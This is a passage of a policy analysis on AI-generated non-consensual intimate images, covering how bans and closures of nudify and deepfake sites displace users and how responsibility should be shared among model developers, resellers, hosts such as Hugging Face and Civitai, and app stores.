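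A few users move somewhere better after a ban. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) followed users of two misogynist communities that Reddit had banned. It estimated that the bans led 46 additional users of one and 21 of the other to post in a forum for people leaving such movements. These numbers are tiny, but a count of displaced activity would miss these users.

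Grok on X is the best example of harmful AI-made images declining on the site that banned them. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the Grok images it sampled on X around the end of December 2025 showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. People could still use Grok's own website and app to make images far more explicit than X allowed. The restriction was useful anyway, because images posted on X are visible to the woman in the picture and everyone who follows her, while an image made in the app may never be published.

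Until October 2025, one nudify app was mentioned more than any other in the six Reddit communities that *It Takes a Forum* studied. That month its operator changed the app's terms, reserving the right to cancel rewards programmes and remove users' credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other apps. Two thirds of all the posts and comments about nudify apps in those communities contained referral links, which earn free credits for the person sharing them, so much of the promotion evidently depended on the rewards.

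### Closing one site among many

The effect of a closure also depends on how many substitutes are available. San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify sites led 11 of them to close, at least in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Overall demand did not visibly fall. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, so the closures may still have had some effect.

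By April 2026, people who lost access to one nudify site had many others to choose from. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harm, identified 181 nudify sites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The largest had 9 million, so closing it would affect many people, but they could turn to the other 180. Direct visits made up 52.4% of traffic to the top ten, which suggests that many users already know the address. Removing these sites from search results would do little to stop those users.

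Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale found 38 sites dedicated to publishing finished deepfakes in February and March 2026, at least nine months after MrDeepfakes closed. Another 50 sites carried deepfakes alongside other material. Nobody made the same count before the closure, so it is unclear how many of the 38 were replacements.

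In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the domains of 12 deepfake sites under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites had used the likenesses of about 1,200 people. Even if all 12 were among the 38 that Morgan and her colleagues found, 26 of those would remain.

*Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that nobody had been charged when prosecutors announced the seizures. That could matter a great deal, because Vu and colleagues concluded from the Kiwi Farms case that cutting off a site's suppliers is unlikely to work well while the people who maintain it are free to rebuild it. An operator with a backup can reopen under a new address, but would have to win back visitors. The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged many more sites were still running and said the companies hosting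 the content would be an important place to start.

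## How should responsibility be divided along the supply chain?

Bragg suggested starting with the companies that host deepfakes. Others would start with the developers who train the models, the businesses that run them, or the abusers themselves. The choice matters because a company that thinks someone else is responsible has little reason to spend money on the problem.

### Many hands, and who can act most cheaply

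Suppose someone uses a phone app to make a nude image of a colleague from her photograph. A developer trained the model, a reseller ran it, an app maker wrote the app and a store offered it. Each can truthfully say that the others were involved. This is an example of the "many hands" problem, in which it is hard to hold any one person responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the argument for machine learning.

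*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that supply chains make accountability harder. Software used to come mostly from one organisation, which could answer for the whole product. With AI services, each company keeps running its own part, and the parts come together only when a request arrives. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but little beyond that. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon".

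One approach treats accountability as a procedure in which a company explains its conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. If the law holds the wrong company accountable, the regulator hears from a company that doesn't know what went wrong and can't fix it.

A review of their paper on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss new work, notes that the many hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, and for enterprise liability, which makes a business liable for the harm its activities cause. The EU has moved some way in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Under such rules, victims don't have to prove who was careless, but somebody still has to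 decide which companies the rules cover.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party need not be the most blameworthy. The person who uploaded the colleague's photograph is the most to blame, but a company may be able to stop a thousand such people for less than the police would spend on finding one.

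For AI images, the cost of prevention includes the lawful pictures that a check blocks by mistake. Suppose a share *p* of requests is abusive. A check costs *k* per request, catches a share *r* of the abusive ones and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, and each wrong refusal costs the user *w*. With *d* again standing for the share displaced to other services, the cost of each picture prevented is

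[*k* + *f*(1 − *p*)*w*] / [*pr*(1 − *d*)]

In a made-up but plausible example, a reseller handles a million edits, of which one in 1,000 is abusive. Checking them costs $500. The filter catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the others, and each wrongful refusal costs 50 cents. The total is about $1,000 for 900 abusive pictures prevented, or $1.11 each. If 60% of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, the cost rises to $2.78 per picture prevented. If only one request in 100,000 is abusive, it rises to about $111, even if none of the blocked users succeed elsewhere. Checks therefore cost least per picture prevented where abuse is concentrated, such as at image-editing services that accept photographs of strangers.

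### Developers first

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for starting with developers. They argue that a few choices made before release shape every later use. In their view, a developer that trains a realistic video model on poorly filtered data, adds no lasting safeguards and then releases the weights foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced. They add that hosts that don't look for models designed for abuse amplify the harm.

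Kamachee and colleagues' best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI changed its training data between generations. They counted what each generation had produced on Civitai. The counts cover sexual content in general, because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems.

| Generation | Did the developer filter out sexual images? | Search hits for sexual content | Altered models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per ordinary model |
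|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2022 | Not effectively | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Second, November 2022 | Yes | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| Successor, July 2023 | Apparently not | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The raw counts probably exaggerate the filter's effect. The ratios imply about 75,700 ordinary models built on the first generation and only about 930 on the second, so people mostly ignored the second generation for ordinary purposes too. If the second generation had the same ratio of sexual to ordinary models as the first, there would have been about 455 sexual models built on it. There were 186, a reduction of about 60%, which is still large but well short of the 99.5% drop in the raw counts.

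However, the filter may have made the second generation unpopular. One forum user wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images, though others complained about how it handled celebrities and artists. Stability AI seems to have dropped the filter after the backlash. A developer that filters when others don't risks losing users to them, which is a reason to prefer a rule that binds all developers.

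Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two families accounted for 86% of search hits in three sexual Reddit communities, compared with 40% in three ordinary ones. If use is that concentrated, a few developers could make a big difference. But the measure is a poor predictor of misuse. By the same method, Grok, a closed model, looked less associated with sexual content than with ordinary content in November 2025, a few weeks before people used it to digitally undress women on a huge scale. That episode also shows that keeping the weights private doesn't protect people if the company running the model doesn't filter requests.

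The ten developers reported very little about safeguards. Two mentioned filtering sexual images from the training data, and two mentioned testing for sexual content. In each pair, one gave this information only in a short email to the researchers. None described measures to make the model resist retraining, or a staged release in which a limited group tries the model first. Five had licences that forbid NCII, but a licence is the hardest of these measures to enforce once people have downloaded the model. The researchers read only English-language reports, and developers may do more than they publish.

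Safeguards built into an open-weight model make abuse harder but don't prevent it. If developers filter the training data, users can later train the model on what was left out. Developers can also try "unlearning", which suppresses an ability after training, but a little retraining undoes most current versions. One newer method withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that action by developers would still help, even though unsafe models are already out and other developers will release more. They say many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little skill, who will give up if it becomes difficult. They compare this to online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is good, but it concerns companies that help people find files, so it supports action by hosts at least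 as much as by developers.

Another objection is that developers of general-purpose models can't foresee many of the uses, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out. This is a fair objection for a language model that ends up in a bank or a hospital, but a weak one for a realistic image editor, because developers have known since 2022 that some people will use such tools to undress others. Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, reflects a similar view. It lets the state's attorney general sue a developer or provider whose image technology someone used to make a deepfake, if the company lacked reasonable safeguards.

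### Whoever runs or sells the tool

The company that runs a model can see and refuse each request, and often gets paid for it. Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face for the Joint Economic Committee quotes an AI Forensics researcher who argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" a tool shouldn't excuse a company from responsibility for "predictable outcomes". On this view, a company is at fault for offering the tool without controls.

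It is hard to decide who counts as running an AI system. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a big provider depends very little on any single customer, while the customer may depend on it completely. The provider can therefore write a take-it-or-leave-it contract that disclaims responsibility for whatever happens. A contract that makes a two-person app company answerable for every output of a model it can't inspect mostly reflects the provider's bargaining power.

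European data protection law offers a way around this, because the EU's top court looks at who actually influences the processing of personal data and gives that more weight than the contract. Cobbe and colleagues draw three points from its rulings:

- A company can be responsible because of its influence, even if it never sees the data.
- Using somebody else's platform is no excuse.
- A company is not usually responsible for earlier or later stages that it doesn't influence.

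These would carry over quite well to image models. The reseller would be responsible for its filter and the app maker for what it invites users to do, but neither would be responsible for the training data.

Pushing all responsibility downstream would also leave some duties with customers who can't perform them. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act for this in 2023, because a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could have become responsible for how the provider trained and tested it. Copyright has a similar problem. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examined policy and legal documents, which put primary responsibility on developers but leave some of the risk with the companies that use their models, and found no enforcement mechanism that reached those companies. According to one of the documents, a British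 government assessment, small firms were expected to have fewer resources for checking whether the models they use comply.

### Neutral hosts and guilty users

Supporters of neutral hosting would leave files alone and pursue the people who misuse them. 404 Media, though very critical of Hugging Face, set out the main argument for this approach, which is that a model of a real person can be used lawfully and produces sexual content only if somebody makes it do so. Hosts that judge lawful files by their possible uses could become as arbitrary as the payment companies.

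Hugging Face's executives have published a similar but vaguer view. In a 2024 article for Teen Vogue, they called non-consensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" that must end, and wrote that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". Transformer replied that the company should take some responsibility itself. The executives did not write that hosts have no duties, and Hugging Face's own policy bans sexual content made without consent. But assigning a duty to all of society does not give any individual moderator a reason to check a given file.

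Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, has promised a different kind of neutrality. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), pledged an open platform with models from "every model builder" and a free choice of cloud and hardware. The pledge is aimed at Nvidia's competitors and their customers, and doesn't commit the site to hosting everything.

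Scale is the better argument for neutrality, but nobody needs to review every model. Huang puts the number on Hugging Face at more than 3 million. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, well over a century of work for one person. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues instead searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people often associate with abusive models, and found more than 29,000 matches, most of them on Civitai. They counted only sexual image generators on Civitai, but image and video generators of any kind on Hugging Face.

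Some of the terms also appear in the names of ordinary models, so a match does not show that a model breaks a rule. The matches are still useful as a queue for review. Reviewing 29,000 models at five minutes each would take about 2,400 hours, less than two years' work for one moderator, so neither company can plausibly claim that it cannot afford the review.

The argument for neutrality is therefore strongest for general models that a host only stores, and weakest for files whose names indicate an abusive purpose and for Spaces, which run on the host's own computers. Leaving all enforcement to the police also fails when abusers are anonymous.

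### Sharing by knowledge and control

A fourth group would divide the duties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while still holding the final user responsible. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) also calls for laws that hold companies across the whole chain accountable. Cobbe and colleagues would limit the principle because some suppliers provide only supporting services that barely affect the outcome, and the rest affect it to different degrees.

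This seems the right principle, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it can reward ignorance. If the law considered only what each company actually knew, a reseller that never looked at its traffic would have a lighter duty than one that did. Internet companies faced a similar incentive after 1995, when a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated its message boards. The remedy is to ask what a company could have learned at reasonable cost.

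The other is that when every company shares a duty, it is easy for none of them to perform it. The copyright documents assigned duties along the chain but didn't consistently specify what happens if a company fails to perform them, or if two duties conflict. Some risks also arise only when products are combined, such as an ordinary image model and a LoRA of one woman's face, where neither supplier did anything unusual. A workable scheme has to name who acts first on each route and who steps in if that company doesn't.

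### The same request by three routes

The person with the colleague's photograph could use an app whose developer buys access to a closed model, a Space that runs an open-weight model, or an app-store app whose model nobody has disclosed. The table gives one view of who should act first in each case, based on what each company can see and change.

| Route | Who should act first | Cost | Likely errors | Who steps in |
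|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a reseller | The reseller, with a filter on every request | A fraction of a cent per request | Blocks some lawful nudity; misses degrading images without nudity | The developer retrains the model; the reseller cuts off the app |
| Open-weight model on a Space | The Space's author, with a check on results | Little, since ready-made checks exist | As above, plus authors who never add one | The host tests the Space and suspends it |
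| App in a store | The app maker, through design and filters | Low for a narrow app, higher for a general editor | The maker may be careless or dishonest | The model's supplier cuts off the app; the store removes it |

On the first route, the reseller's filter is probably the cheapest protection because one system serves every customer. Training the model to refuse is also cheap per request, and only the developer can do it. Neither the filter nor the model can detect whether the woman agreed, so they have to refuse some pictures that she might have wanted. A lingerie shop or a medical publisher will sometimes have legitimate requests refused, and can ask the reseller for different settings. The app maker has an even cheaper option that people tend to overlook, which is to limit what users can request. For example, an app that restores old photographs can offer a "restore" button instead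 of a box for typed instructions, which removes most of the opportunity for misuse.

Space authors could add a check, but AI Forensics found that they rarely do. Many are hobbyists with nothing to lose, so the host is more dependable. If Hugging Face tested the 100 most-used image-editing Spaces every week with 20 pictures each, the 2,000 edits would cost $100 at an assumed five cents each, plus a moderator's time to look at the failures. A Space that complies with one abusive request in five would pass all 20 tests only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), while one that complies with one request in 100 would pass 82% of the time. The tests would catch the blatant cases, which seem to be the most common. They would also catch a demo meant for consenting adults, and its author could reasonably ask for an exception that depends on verified consent.

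The app store sees less of the misuse than anyone else in the supply chain, and its penalty is the least precise. Removing an app also affects ordinary users and may not stop copies already installed, while the model's supplier can block the next request. If a general-purpose editing app is misused, the store should therefore give its maker a short deadline to fix the problem and remove the app only if the maker misses it. The store should remove an app built for abuse immediately.

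Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids all three routes. This is the best reason to expect more preparation from developers who release weights than from developers who can correct a mistake later.

### What the companies could do together

Hosts could share a list of models that any of them has removed for abuse. Civitai already keeps its own list of such models' digital fingerprints, and a shared one would have been very effective against the copies that users moved to Hugging Face in 2025. A computer can check a fingerprint almost instantly. But the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so a better list would also let hosts compare what models do. For a LoRA, a host could multiply the two matrices together and compare the product with those of known files.

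The list would also have to give the reason for each removal, because hosts have different rules. Civitai banned all models of real people, whereas Hugging Face's policy did not expressly forbid them when 404 Media examined it. A host that blocked every entry would be adopting another company's rules without deciding to. The list should contain only fingerprints and reasons, because abusers could use names and links to find the models.

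Reports from app makers to model developers would help close the gap in knowledge between them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, concludes that developers may lack data on how people use their models, while app makers know little about the models' design. A useful report could state the model's version, the kind of request that got through, and roughly how often, without including customers' photographs. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI services could check who their customers are, as banks do, but concede that this would show them only one or two steps of the supply chain.

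App stores could see more of the supply chain at little cost by requiring each AI app to name its model supplier in confidence. If a tester found an app that digitally undresses people, the store could tell the supplier the same day. Dishonest app makers would lie, but the supplier could check its customer records, and a lie would justify removing the app. Even researchers now struggle to establish who supplies whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of these relationships as underdeveloped.

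Testing before listing is practical for tools that the host runs, as AI Forensics showed with its August prototype. Testing every model file would cost far more. A host could compromise by listing a new image model at once but keeping it out of search results and rankings until it passes a test. Most files would never attract enough interest to need a test urgently.

Open-weight models need a harder test, because users will alter them. Kamachee and colleagues recommend that developers retrain a model on harmful material, as an abuser would, and then measure what it can do. None of the ten video developers reported doing this. Kamachee and colleagues also warn that some measures, such as staged release, burden academics and small developers more than large companies, so a fair rule would probably depend on a model's realism and number of users.

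Public enforcement data would let outsiders see whether these measures work. They now depend on companies' answers, and Stokel-Walker got none about Hugging Face's uneven removal of attack models. Useful figures would include the number of reports, the time taken to act on them, the share that moderators rejected, and how many removed files came back or appeared on other hosts. A count of removals would not help much, since a host can remove the same model ten times. Companies are unlikely to publish the more useful figures voluntarily. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a developer that discloses more invites more criticism than one that discloses nothing, so a legal requirement would protect developers that are open about their enforcement.

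Sharing makes appeals more important, because every host that uses a common list repeats its mistakes. If the list had 10,000 entries and 1% were wrong, 100 uploaders would lose their work on all of those hosts. The host that added an entry should hear the appeal first because it has the evidence, but someone independent should be able to overrule that host, and the correction should reach every other host automatically. The woman in the photograph needs a way to appeal too. If a host decides that a model doesn't depict her, or that a Space passed its test, she should be able to send the picture she found to someone other than the moderator who turned her down.
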